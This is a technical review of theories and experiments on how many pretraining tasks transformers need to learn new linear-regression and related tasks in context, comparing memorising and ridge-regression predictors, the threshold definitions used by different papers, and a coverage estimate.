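# How many pretraining tasks in-context learning needs: theories of the threshold and the evidence for each

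## In-context learning, the task pool and the two solutions a model can learn

In-context learning is a trained sequence model's ability to solve a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, given a few English sentences with their Italian translations and then a new English sentence, a model will often translate the new sentence correctly, even if it had no specific training in translation. The ability drew wide attention in 2020, when Brown and colleagues demonstrated it in the language model GPT-3. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) lists among the open questions how diverse the training tasks must be before a model can solve a task that was not among them.

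Experiments suggest that a model trained on few tasks handles only those tasks, while a model trained on enough tasks also solves new ones. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found this change between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks in one set-up. Theorists disagree about what determines the threshold.

### Pretraining, transformers and the task pool

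Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model predicts the next element of each sequence from the elements before it. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights to reduce the prediction error (the loss). The weights stay fixed once training ends, so the model can adapt to a new prompt only through the computation those weights carry out.

Most models in this literature are transformers. A transformer represents each element of the sequence as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each usually with two parts. Attention compares the vector at one position with the vectors at other positions and brings in information from those that match. A feed-forward network, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then applies a nonlinear function to the result. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes attention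 as retrieving information and the MLP as processing it. An MLP can also store answers in its weights. It does so in the small transformer analysed in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024), where attention copies an answer from the prompt.

A model can use the examples in a prompt in two ways. It can identify which of its training tasks produced them and apply that task, or it can work out the task from the examples alone, whether or not the task occurred in training. Both adapt to the prompt, and some authors count both as in-context learning. The dispute about thresholds concerns the stronger ability, solving a task absent from pretraining, and "in-context learning" refers to that ability here unless otherwise noted.

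Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to sort a large language corpus into tasks or how to measure their diversity, so experimenters build artificial data. They draw M tasks at random from a wide distribution and generate every pretraining sequence from one of these tasks. This fixed list of tasks is the task pool, and M is its task diversity. The wide distribution represents everything developers would like a model to do, such as following all the instructions an assistant might receive, and the pool represents the limited sample that training data contain. After training, the experimenters test the model on fresh sequences from tasks in the pool and, separately, on sequences from new tasks drawn from the same wide distribution. Only the test on new tasks detects in-context learning in the strong sense.

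### Linear regression in the prompt

The standard test bed is linear regression. A task is a vector w of d numbers. An example is a pair (x, y), where x is a random vector of the same length and

y = w·x + ε,

with ε a random noise term of variance σ². A prompt consists of L such pairs, all from the same w, followed by one more input x whose y the model must predict. In their main experiments Raventós and colleagues used d = 8, up to 16 examples and σ² = 0.25, and drew every coordinate of w and x from a standard normal distribution. The model made a prediction at every position, so a single sequence posed a series of regression problems with more and more examples, and the loss averaged the squared errors over all of them.

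Each pretraining sequence has new inputs and new noise, so only the M task vectors recur. Earlier experiments drew a new task vector for every sequence, and the transformers learned to perform ridge regression, which is described below. With a finite pool, the outcome is less obvious because two predictors are optimal, one for the pool and one for the wide distribution.

Under squared error, the best prediction is the average value of y given everything in the prompt. The noise averages to zero, so this equals the new x multiplied by the average value of w given the prompt. Both predictors follow from this formula and differ only in the prior, which is the assumption about w before any examples are given.

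Suppose first that w must be one of the M vectors in the pool, each equally likely. The average is then a weighted sum of the stored vectors:

memorising estimate = Σₘ pₘwₘ, with pₘ proportional to exp(−Eₘ / 2σ²) and Eₘ = Σᵢ (yᵢ − wₘ·xᵢ)².

Here Eₘ is the total squared error of the stored vector wₘ on the examples in the prompt, and the weights pₘ add up to one. A vector's weight is larger the better it fits the examples, and falls almost to zero when the fit is bad. Raventós and colleagues call this memorising predictor dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. A network that implements it must encode all M vectors, or M × d numbers, in its parameters in some form.

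Suppose instead that w comes from the wide distribution, a standard normal in every coordinate. The probability of a candidate w given the prompt is then proportional to exp(−½[|y − Xw|²/σ² + |w|²]), where X is the matrix with the L inputs as its rows and y the column of L answers. As a function of w this is a bell curve, so its average sits at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

generalising estimate = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

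where I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression: ordinary least squares with an extra term σ²I that pulls the estimate towards zero when the examples are few or noisy. The pool appears nowhere in the formula, which applies equally well to a task in the pool and to a new one.

The two predictors can give very different answers, even with d = 1. Suppose the pool is {−1, +1}, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt holds five examples, all with x = 1, whose y values average 0.3. The log-odds in favour of +1 over −1 are the difference between the two tasks' total squared errors divided by 2σ², which is 8 times the sum of the y values, or 8 × 1.5 = 12. That makes the odds about 163,000 to one, so the memorising predictor returns almost exactly 1, while ridge regression returns 1.5 / (5 + 0.25) = 0.286.

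More examples do not close the gap between the two estimates. After a single example with y = 0.3, the log-odds are 2.4, and the memorising estimate is 0.83 against 0.24 for ridge. After fifty examples with the same average, the log-odds reach 120 and the ridge estimate is 0.299. If the true task is w = 0.3, more examples bring the ridge estimate closer to the true value, while the memorising predictor approaches complete certainty in a wrong answer.

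### The puzzle about the training objective

Yet the memorising predictor has the lower training loss. In the one-dimensional case, with five examples per prompt and every input equal to 1, ridge regression's average squared error on the pool's two tasks exceeds the unavoidable noise by 0.048, while the memorising predictor's exceeds it by less than 0.0001. On new tasks drawn from the standard normal distribution, the excess is still 0.048 for ridge regression but about 0.4 for the memorising predictor. Pretraining never samples those new tasks, so errors on them don't affect the loss.

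The same holds for any finite pool. The memorising predictor minimises the pretraining loss by construction, so a model that solves new tasks as well as ridge regression does has not minimised its own objective. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call this kind of generalisation "rather paradoxical" and conclude that it must come from the model falling short of the optimum. The two formulas do agree when the pool is so large that the stored vectors fill the space densely enough, but that doesn't explain why Raventós and colleagues saw transformers match ridge regression at pool sizes where the memorising predictor still did much worse on new tasks.

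The memorising predictor does as well as any predictor can on fresh sequences, provided they come from tasks in the pool, unlike an overfitted model, which has stored its training sequences and does badly on fresh ones. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, consider the word "memorising" misleading because the predictor stores the tasks and not the documents they generated. They prefer "specialised". "Memorising" is more common, and it is harmless as long as one remembers that the model has stored tasks.

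A lack of room for all M tasks would only partly answer the puzzle, as Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. It could explain why a model misses the optimum, but not why, of the countless functions that miss it, the model ends up close to the one that is correct for the wide distribution. They also ask why some models first behave like the generalising predictor and then, with more training, switch to memorising. A satisfactory theory of the threshold should account for both the solution the model reaches and this change during training.

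### Two other test beds

Wurgaft and colleagues show that the same pair of solutions exists in settings well beyond regression. In each setting, the memorising predictor uses the pool as its prior and the generalising predictor uses the wide distribution. The form of a "task" differs between settings, which matters when comparing values of M across experiments.

In the second test bed, the model must label an item that also appears, with its label, earlier in the prompt. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, developed it with images of handwritten characters. The prompt contained eight image–label pairs followed by a query image to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either store the label, which they call in-weights learning, or copy it from the prompt when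 the character appeared there. They tested in-context learning on new characters with newly assigned labels, and in-weights learning on familiar characters missing from the prompt. When they raised the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning declined. Nguyen and Reddy simplified the design to a pool of M random vectors, each with a random label of +1 or −1. The query is always a copy of one of the items in the prompt, and a task is a single item–label pair. The memorising predictor looks the query up in the stored list and ignores the prompt, while the generalising predictor finds the matching item in the prompt and copies its label. Copying also solves the training task completely, so the objective does not favour memorising over copying as it does in regression. Even so, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature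 of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning faded over long training in such a case and that stored labels took its place.

The third test bed is the prediction of sequences from a finite set of random processes. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, use Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their pool holds between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten states and its own table of transition probabilities, and every training sequence comes from one chain. The memorising predictor, which they call "retrieval", averages the predictions of the stored tables, weighting each table by the probability it gives to the transitions in the prompt. The generalising predictor, "inference", uses counts from the prompt. If the current state is i, it assigns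 to state j the probability (1 + the number of times j has followed i) / (10 + the number of times i has occurred before). If i has occurred 20 times before and j followed it five times, the probability is 6/30, or 0.2. Each predictor also has a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs, ignoring the order. Gibson and colleagues observe transformers passing through these cruder versions during training.

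Cagnetta and Christensen use a simpler model in which token order doesn't matter. Each task is a probability distribution over K possible tokens, and each sequence is a run of independent draws from it. The generalising predictor is then the add-one rule, which estimates a token's probability after t tokens as (n + 1)/(t + K), where n is the number of times that token has appeared. Their calculation shows that memorising has a second advantage besides lower training loss, which is that its error falls faster as the prompt grows. Identifying one of M known distributions takes only about log M tokens, after which the remaining error shrinks exponentially. Estimating an unknown distribution from scratch leaves an excess loss of roughly (K − 1)/(2t) once t is well above K, so doubling the prompt only halves it. Gibson and colleagues make the same observation about Markov chains, and note that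 memorising requires the network to encode every chain in its parameters.

### What an asymptotic theory can settle

Much of the theory about the threshold is asymptotic, meaning that it describes how the threshold grows as the dimension d, the context length L or the number of pretraining sequences n becomes large. This is mostly because exact formulas can rarely be derived for a finite network trained on a finite random pool, while random fluctuations tend to average out when everything is large.

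Theories often use the proportional limit, in which several quantities go to infinity together while their ratios stay fixed. Lu and colleagues fix L/d, M/d and n/d². The number of examples L scales with d because estimating a vector of d numbers takes on the order of d examples. The number of tasks M also scales with d, because estimating the spread of the task distribution in every direction takes on the order of d tasks. The number of training sequences n scales with d² because their simplified attention model has about d² adjustable parameters. In this limit, the error on new tasks becomes a deterministic function of the ratios and the noise level, and it closely matches simulations of the simplified model with d = 100.

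Experiments can test a result of this type by comparing dimensions. If the threshold grows in proportion to d, doubling d should double the threshold. But proportionality does not determine the threshold at a given d. At d = 8, thresholds of 8 tasks and 16,000 tasks are both compatible with linear growth. An exact calculation, such as that of Lu and colleagues, supplies the constant of proportionality, but only for the model it solves, and a full transformer may have a different one. Corrections that vanish as d grows may also still be large at d = 8, where many of the experiments take place. Some theories also give a scale but no sharp boundary. In Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, the excess loss of the best possible learner of the stored solution falls smoothly, in proportion to MK/nL, so any cut-off is partly a matter of convention.

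Cagnetta and Christensen argue that with M fixed and n going to infinity, a sufficiently expressive and well-trained model must end up with the memorising solution, however large the finite pool. If M grows along with n, the model can still learn the generalising solution. Two theories may therefore differ on whether a threshold exists simply because they use different limits.

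## The experiment that found a threshold in linear regression

Two papers from 2022 had already linked in-context learning to the number of training tasks, using images. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) built its training tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task was a copy of MNIST scrambled by a random matrix, which mixed the pixels of every image, and a random permutation, which reassigned the ten labels. A transformer received images and labels from one task and had to predict the label of each new image. Every task had its own scrambling, so the model could label images from a new task only by learning from the examples in the prompt.

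After training on few tasks, the transformer labelled images from those tasks correctly from the start, and further examples didn't improve its accuracy. After training on more tasks, its accuracy rose as the prompt gave more examples, but only on the training tasks, which suggests that it was using the examples to identify the task. With still more training tasks, accuracy also rose on new tasks. A model trained on scrambled digits could label scrambled pictures of clothing with 62% accuracy after 99 examples, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy improved on new tasks only with at least 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks and a large enough model.

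The result also depended on how the researchers trained the model. In many runs, the loss stayed on a plateau for thousands of steps before it dropped. Larger task pools lengthened the plateau, and larger batches shortened it. So after 50,000 steps, a model could solve new tasks only if the pool was large enough to prevent memorising but small enough for the model to have left the plateau.

Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning in their character-labelling experiments needed both many classes and "bursty" training sequences, in which the query's class appeared three times among the eight labelled images. The improvement described earlier, up to 1,600 classes, occurred with 90% of sequences bursty. In-context learning improved again at 12,800 classes, which the researchers obtained by rotating and flipping the characters. This second improvement is harder to interpret, because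 a symmetric character looks the same after a flip but gets a second label, and ambiguous labels encourage in-context learning on their own.

Neither study had a formula for the best predictor on its pool of pretraining tasks, which left two possible explanations when a model began to solve new tasks. The model might have departed from that predictor, or the pool might have grown to resemble the wide distribution so closely that the best predictor for one was nearly the best for the other. Experiments on linear regression can distinguish these explanations because both predictors have exact formulas.

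### Design

Raventós and colleagues used the regression problem and settings described above, with d = 8. Their base model was a GPT-2-style transformer with 8 layers, 128-dimensional vectors and two attention heads per layer. They trained it for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, 128 million sequences in all. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, rose steadily during the first half of training and then fell back to zero.

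They trained a separate model for each pool size, up to 2²⁰ tasks (about a million). Every model received the same total amount of data, so larger pools meant fewer sequences per task: about 2 million with 2⁶ tasks, 7,800 with 2¹⁴ and 122 with 2²⁰.

Besides the loss on pool tasks and on new tasks, they measured how far each model's predictions were from those of the memorising predictor and of ridge regression, using the average squared difference divided by d. This is a stricter test than the loss, since two predictors can make errors of similar size while giving different answers.

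### Between the two predictors

With pools of up to about 2⁶ tasks, the trained model closely matched the memorising predictor. It did as well as possible on the pool's tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new tasks.

Above 2⁶ tasks, the model's predictions began to differ from those of the memorising predictor. Both approached ridge regression as the pool grew, but the model did so much faster and was soon far more accurate on new tasks. On the pool's own tasks it was less accurate than the memorising predictor, so its training loss was above the minimum. The pool's growing resemblance to the wide distribution cannot alone explain the model's accuracy on new tasks, because the memorising predictor would then have done equally well on them.

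In a second test, Raventós and colleagues took pairs of task vectors from the pool and moved gradually from one to the other, keeping the vector's length fixed at the pair's average. The midpoint is usually far from every task in the pool, and the memorising predictor performed poorly there at all three pool sizes. With 2⁵ tasks in the pool, the model did just as badly. With 2¹⁰ it did better than the memorising predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression.

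### Extra data has opposite effects on either side of the threshold

The change from one predictor to the other was gradual, so the loss curves showed no obvious threshold. Raventós and colleagues found one by training the models on more data from the same pools. Because the memorising predictor minimises the training loss whatever the size of the pool, one would expect more sequences per task to move a model towards it.

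Raventós and colleagues increased the batch size from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024, keeping the number of steps fixed. For pools of up to 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra data moved the model further from ridge regression, as expected. From 2¹⁵ tasks upwards, it moved the model closer to ridge regression, both on new tasks and on the pool's own tasks. The researchers therefore define the threshold as the pool size at which extra data begins to reduce, rather than increase, a model's distance from ridge regression on new tasks. In most of their experiments, they located it by comparing batches of 256 and 512.

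Larger batches also make each weight update less noisy, which could have produced the reversal by itself. But doubling the number of steps at a batch size of 256 put the threshold in the same place. Models trained with batches of 128, 256 and 512 also behaved identically at every pool size when the number of steps was adjusted so that each model processed the same number of sequences. The total number of sequences therefore seems to be what matters, at least within this range.

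The reversal also occurred between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks when the researchers drew the coordinates of the task vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. Ridge regression is not optimal for these tasks, so they compared the models with a transformer trained on an unlimited supply of tasks instead.

Raventós and colleagues infer that the gradual change would become a sudden jump, which they call an algorithmic phase transition, if the number of sequences per task went to infinity. For the base model, they extrapolate from a fourfold increase in data. Their inference also appears to conflict with Cagnetta and Christensen's argument that unlimited data must eventually lead to memorising. The two claims are compatible if ordinary training fails to reach the network's best available solution, but the experiment can't establish that this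 failure would last indefinitely.

### Would longer training restore memorising?

A model trained on fewer tasks than the threshold typically moves closer to ridge regression early in training, then away from it and towards the memorising predictor. A model trained on more tasks than the threshold could therefore be going through the same process but not yet have started to move away from ridge regression.

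To test this, Raventós and colleagues used a small model with 4 layers and 64-dimensional vectors, which has a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks (about 2¹¹·⁵). They extended its training from 500,000 to 2 million steps and doubled the batch size, so it trained on eight times as much data. The threshold did not move. Models trained on more tasks than the threshold kept approaching ridge regression throughout training and ended about as close to it as models trained on an unlimited supply of tasks.

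The timing of the turning points gives a second argument. For pools of up to 2¹⁰ tasks, the step t* at which a model came closest to ridge regression followed a power law,

t* ∝ M^0.47,

so doubling the pool delayed the turning point by a factor of about 1.4. If the law had continued to hold, a model with 2¹² tasks would have turned back only about 1.9 times as late as one with 2¹⁰. Instead, models with more than 2¹⁰ tasks were still approaching ridge regression after 2 million steps. The break comes slightly below the threshold found by comparing batch sizes, but close enough to suggest a common cause.

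This is good evidence that the threshold is more than a side effect of stopping at 500,000 steps, but weaker evidence about unlimited training, partly because of the learning rate. In the long runs, the rate peaked at step 250,000 and then fell steadily to zero, so the weights could move less and less. A slow return to memorising might not have had time to appear. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge both the decaying rate and the finite number of steps, and conclude only that under-fitting is not the whole cause.

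They also compared the weights of the trained networks. Averaging the weights of two networks often produces a network that works about as well as they do if they have found versions of the same solution, but the average usually works badly if their solutions differ. For small models trained on about 2¹³ tasks or more, averaging with a model trained on unlimited tasks barely raised the training loss, but it raised the loss sharply for those trained on fewer tasks. Models trained on many tasks therefore resemble the unlimited-task model in their weights as well as in their predictions.

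### A blurred memory of the pool

A simple explanation is that the network does store every task, but imprecisely. Each stored vector would then be slightly blurred, and enough blurred vectors might together resemble the wide distribution. Raventós and colleagues tested this idea by constructing the predictor that such a memory would produce.

They replaced each stored vector wₘ with a small bell-shaped cloud of variance ε² centred on it. For each cloud, the best estimate of the task given the prompt is

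vₘ = (XᵀX/σ² + I/ε²)⁻¹(Xᵀy/σ² + wₘ/ε²).

This is a form of ridge regression that pulls the estimate towards wₘ instead of zero. The smoothed predictor averages the vₘ, giving more weight to clouds that fit the examples better. When ε is close to zero, it reduces to the memorising predictor.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the memorising estimate was almost exactly 1 and the ridge estimate was 0.286. With ε² = 0.25, the clouds around +1 and −1 give estimates of 0.417 and 0.083. Weighting these by the odds, about 7.4 to one in favour of the first, gives a smoothed estimate of 0.377. Moderate smoothing removes most of the difference between memorising and ridge regression in this case.

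Raventós and colleagues chose the value of ε that worked best on new tasks. This gave the smoothed predictor an advantage, because pretraining includes no new tasks that could be used to tune ε. With 2¹³ or more pretraining tasks, the transformer still did better on new tasks, so equal, random imprecision in the stored vectors can't explain the transformer's behavior near the threshold.

A network might also store the tasks imperfectly in other ways. Blurring widens the prior because the clouds raise the variance of the stored vectors in each coordinate from about 1 to about 1 + ε², whereas the wide distribution has a variance of exactly 1. A network that blurred the vectors and also shrank them slightly towards zero would avoid this extra variance. A network might instead keep only summary statistics of the pool, such as its mean and spread, and discard the individual vectors. This is close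 to the later reading by Turnbull and Simon, who argue that what matters is how Gaussian the pool is, not how many tasks it contains.

### Growth with dimension

Raventós and colleagues next varied the dimension, d. They set the maximum number of examples to 2d and raised the noise variance in proportion to d to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The base model was too small to match ridge regression at d = 32, so they used a larger one for every dimension, with 12 layers, 256-dimensional vectors and four attention heads.

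| Dimension d | Maximum examples L | Noise variance σ² | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 0.25 | 2¹⁴ (16,384) |
| 16 | 32 | 0.5 | 2¹⁵ (32,768) |
| 32 | 64 | 1 | 2¹⁶ (65,536) |

The threshold roughly doubled each time the dimension d doubled, staying at about 2,000 tasks per dimension. Raventós and colleagues call this linear growth remarkable, because the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with d. The threshold rose about fourfold from 8 to 32 dimensions, whereas doubling with each added dimension would have multiplied it by 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million. With 2²⁰ tasks, the transformer stayed about equally close to ridge regression at all three values of d, while the memorising predictor moved further from ridge regression as d rose.

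The data rule out growth that fast, but three points are too few to establish a straight line. The pool sizes are powers of two, so each threshold is known only to within a factor of about two. The true increase between d = 8 and d = 32 could therefore be anywhere from twofold to eightfold, which corresponds to growth between d^0.5 and d^1.5.

The design also can't separate the effect of dimension from that of context length. Since L was always 2d, a threshold proportional to L and independent of d would have given the same results. Using the same model for every d avoided changes in architecture, but the network and the number of training steps did not grow with the problem. A theory that relates the threshold to the amount of data or the number of weights would need to account for this.

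### Weight decay and model size

Weight decay is a form of regularisation that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. When Raventós and colleagues increased it over three orders of magnitude, the base model's threshold fell consistently. Above the threshold, however, models with more weight decay were further from ridge regression. A lower threshold means that extra data begins to help at a smaller pool size, not that the model is better. Because this explicit penalty on the weights lowers the threshold, the researchers suggest that implicit regularisation, a bias in ordinary training towards some solutions over others, may produce the threshold when there is no weight decay.

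Wider vectors or more layers raised the threshold in the small model, but wider vectors made no difference in the base model over the range tested. Raventós and colleagues propose that capacity limits memorising in the small model but no longer does in the base model. The larger model used to compare dimensions fits this explanation, since its threshold at d = 8 was also about 2¹⁴, although it was trained with a learning rate ten times lower.

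With the standard GPT-2 layout, the base model has eight times as many weights in its layers as the small model, and its threshold is about eight times as high. This would happen if the number of tasks a network can store grew in proportion to its size, but then the widened base models should also have had a higher threshold, and they did not. Later papers disagree about whether size matters because it limits how many tasks a network can store or because it changes how quickly the network memorises them.

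### Repetitions by other groups

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) describes a separate run of the experiment with the same base model, batch size and number of steps, and with prompts of 15 examples. The final models again matched the memorising predictor up to 2⁶ tasks, matched ridge regression from 2¹² tasks onwards, and matched neither between 2⁷ and 2¹¹. This is consistent with the higher threshold found by Raventós and colleagues, because 2¹² is the number of tasks from which the final model's loss on new tasks matches ridge regression's. A model trained on 2¹² or 2¹³ tasks can match ridge regression in this sense even though training on more data would still move it slightly away from ridge regression.

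In the intermediate range, from 2⁷ to 2¹¹ tasks, each model matched the accuracy of ridge regression on new tasks partway through training and then became less accurate. For pools of 2⁸ tasks or more, larger models lost more accuracy, which fits the finding that greater capacity raises the threshold. This loss also occurred at several learning rates, with and without a schedule that changed the rate during training. But that check used a pool of only 2⁷ tasks, where models return towards memorising anyway, so it leaves open whether a constant learning rate would make a model above the threshold return towards memorising too.

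In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with two-layer transformers, keeping d = 8 and 16 examples but halving the noise variance. Their main model ended training close to the memorising predictor with up to 128 tasks and close to ridge regression with 362 or more. The threshold rose slightly with model size across four architectures. Near the threshold, models came closest to ridge regression well before the end of training, which makes it less likely that the runs simply stopped too early. Carroll and colleagues still could not tell whether the cause was limited capacity, too little training or a loss of the network's ability to change late in training.

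Their main model had 2.65 million parameters, more than the roughly 1.6 million weights in the layers of the base model used by Raventós and colleagues. Yet, judging both models by their behaviour at the end of training, it reached ridge regression with about a tenth as many tasks as the base model needed in the 2023 repetition. The experiments differ in depth and noise, among other things, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but parameter count and dimension alone cannot determine the threshold.

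## What "threshold" can mean, and how many tasks coverage alone would require

At d = 8 alone, the pool sizes in the previous section range from 2⁶ to 2¹⁵ tasks. Differences between networks explain some of that spread, but much of it is because papers use "threshold" for different quantities. A theory may predict one of these correctly and make no prediction about the others.

### Four quantities

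The departure threshold is the pool size above which a trained model no longer matches the memorising predictor. To find it, researchers train a model at each pool size, compare its loss or predictions on the pool's tasks with the memorising predictor's, and note where a gap opens. Raventós and colleagues place it at about 2⁶ tasks for their base model. The value depends on how large a gap counts and on the training budget, as extra data narrowed the gap for pools of up to 2¹⁰ tasks. A departure does not prove that the model can solve new tasks, because a barely trained network differs from the memorising predictor at every pool size.

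Raventós and colleagues adopted the reversal threshold, the pool size at which extra data begins to favour generalising. For the same base model, it lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Finding it requires comparing at least two training budgets, and the answer may depend on which budgets are compared.

The onset threshold is the smallest pool of pretraining tasks for which the model generalises at any point during training, even if it later memorises. Researchers have to examine the model throughout the run, because the final weights may no longer show that it generalised. In their Markov-chain experiments, Gibson and colleagues tracked an attention pattern specific to the generalising solution and counted it as present once its score passed 0.45, which put the onset at about 94 chains. The run must last long enough for the generalising solution to form, but further training should matter little,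 because later memorising does not cancel the onset.

The permanence threshold is the pool size above which memorising never follows, however long training lasts. By definition it does not depend on the training budget, but no finite run can establish it, so Gibson and colleagues estimated it by extrapolation. They fitted a curve to the delay between the onset of generalising and the switch to memorising, which grew ever more steeply with the number of chains. The curve goes to infinity at about 7,000 chains, some 75 times the onset threshold of the same network. Between the two thresholds, in-context learning is transient.

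### Sharp transition or smooth crossover

In that transient range, a model first moves towards the generalising predictor and then away from it. Doubling the data brings the model closer if this turning point comes after the larger budget, and takes it further away if the turning point comes before the smaller one. A reversal threshold is therefore the pool size at which the turning point falls between the two budgets. Models trained on larger pools tend to turn later, so larger budgets could give a higher threshold.

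A threshold can be a transition, meaning an abrupt change at a definite number of pretraining tasks, M, or a crossover, meaning a gradual change whose exact location is set by convention. Researchers can't tell the two apart from a single curve of error against M, because limited data make even a true transition look gradual. They instead compare curves for several data sizes, a technique from physics called finite-size scaling. If the curves grow steeper with more data and keep crossing at the same M, that is evidence of a transition. If the crossing point keeps moving as the data grow, the change is a crossover whose position depends on the amount of data.

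In the small model of Raventós and colleagues, the turning point t* grows with the number of tasks in the pool, M, as t* ∝ M^0.47. The largest pool whose model turns back before the end of a run therefore grows as the number of steps to the power 1/0.47, or about 2.1. Quadrupling the steps should then have raised the threshold about 19-fold, but it stayed where it was. Even with the caveat about the falling learning rate, a shift that large would have been hard to miss.

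Cagnetta and Christensen found the opposite pattern in experiments with runs of independent tokens. They trained one-layer transformers on pools of different numbers of tasks, M, and plotted the error on new tasks against the number of training sequences. The error rose steeply at a different point for each pool, but the rises coincided when they divided the number of training tokens by MK, the number of probabilities needed to describe the whole pool. The turning point was therefore proportional to M, so doubling the data would double any reversal threshold. Their models had no fixed pool size above which extra data kept favouring the generalising solution.

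Differences between repeated runs also suggest a sharp threshold. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same pool of 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Some formed the generalising solution early, and the others had not formed it after 50,000 steps. An average over such runs would change smoothly with M even though each run either forms the solution or does not.

A theory can also contain both a transition and a crossover. In the model that Lu and colleagues solved, the difference between the error on new tasks and the error on pool tasks has a sharp corner only when the prompts and the training data are both unlimited relative to the dimension. Otherwise it declines smoothly, roughly as 1/M for large pools.

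### Why the order of limits matters

If the number of training sequences n is fixed and the pool of tasks grows without limit, almost every sequence eventually comes from a different task, so storing tasks brings no benefit. If n is large enough for the model to learn anything useful, it learns to generalise.

If the pool stays fixed while n grows, a sufficiently expressive and well-trained model must eventually memorise. The same starting values of M and n can therefore lead to generalising or memorising, depending on which limit is taken.

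In Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, a model can generalise once the amount of data, n, reaches a threshold that does not depend on the pool size, M. Memorising requires an amount of data proportional to M. The interval between these two amounts widens as the pool grows, but it is finite for every finite pool. If M and n grow together, the outcome depends on their ratio.

Turnbull and Simon obtain the same sequence in kernel regression, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between a new input and the training inputs. With d = 5, seven examples per prompt and 16 tasks, the error on new tasks first approaches that of ridge regression, then rises to that of the memorising predictor as the training data grows. They checked the calculated curve against experiments with up to 50,000 sequences and extended the calculation to 10¹² sequences. A researcher who stopped adding data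 when the error was lowest would have seen a model that solved new tasks, with no sign that more data would make it worse. The permanence threshold for such a learner is infinite, even though it generalises for a while.

The argument fails if the model cannot represent the memorising predictor. Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention, the simplified attention model that Lu and colleagues solved, cannot represent it. Even with unlimited data at fixed M, linear attention can't become the memorising predictor, so it never shows transience. A threshold derived for it is therefore no evidence about when a full transformer would return to memorising.

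Lu and colleagues show that the order of limits can also matter for prompt length and the strength of a penalty on large weights. Their example has a pool of d/2 tasks, 2d² training sequences and a noise variance of 0.01, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1.01. If the prompts become infinitely long before the penalty goes to zero, their formula gives an error on new tasks of about 0.51. If the penalty goes to zero first, the error grows without bound as the prompts lengthen. Simulations with a tiny penalty and long prompts matched the second result. With the same pool size, a model can therefore either recover about half of the signal or fail completely, depending on the order of the limits, which a summary of the theory could easily omit.

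### The coverage estimate

In the simplest account of in-context learning, the model never departs from the training objective. It would always be the memorising predictor, and it would solve a new task once the pool contained a close neighbour of that task. Any other theory has to explain the experiments better than this account does, so it helps to know how many pretraining tasks this account would require.

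With a long prompt, the memorising predictor settles on a single stored vector, which Lu and colleagues show is nearest to the true task vector. The remaining error depends on the distance between the two, expressed as a fraction δ of the true vector's length. To solve new tasks to relative accuracy δ, the predictor therefore needs enough stored vectors that almost any new task vector lies within that distance of one of them.

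In high dimensions, vectors with standard normal coordinates have nearly equal lengths, close to √d. They lie near the surface of a sphere, and that surface has d − 1 dimensions. A patch with a radius δ times that of the sphere covers a fraction of the surface of roughly δ^(d−1), just as halving the width of a square tile divides its area by four. Covering the whole surface then takes about

M ≈ (1/δ)^(d−1)

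tasks.

A reasonable value for δ can be based on the accuracy of ridge regression. With the noise levels and prompt lengths that Raventós and colleagues used, ridge regression's error at the end of the prompt is about 0.2 of the true vector's length at all three dimensions they tested. Setting δ = 0.25 requires slightly less accuracy than ridge regression achieves. The table compares the estimate for three values of δ with the measured reversal thresholds.

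| Dimension d | Coverage, δ = 0.5 | Coverage, δ = 0.25 | Coverage, δ = 0.1 | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2⁷ | 2¹⁴ | 2²³ | 2¹⁴ |
| 16 | 2¹⁵ | 2³⁰ | 2⁵⁰ | 2¹⁵ |
| 32 | 2³¹ | 2⁶² | 2¹⁰³ | 2¹⁶ |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the patch's shape. For δ = 0.25, including it raises the requirement about 7-fold at d = 8 and about 17-fold at d = 32. The sphere is also only a fair approximation at d = 8, where vector lengths typically vary by about a quarter.

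At d = 8, the estimate for δ = 0.25 equals the measured threshold, but this is a coincidence, not evidence that transformers generalise because the pool has filled the space. The memorising predictor still did much worse than ridge regression at that pool size, as one would expect if the constant raises the true requirement. One can also choose δ to make the formula match almost any threshold at a single dimension.

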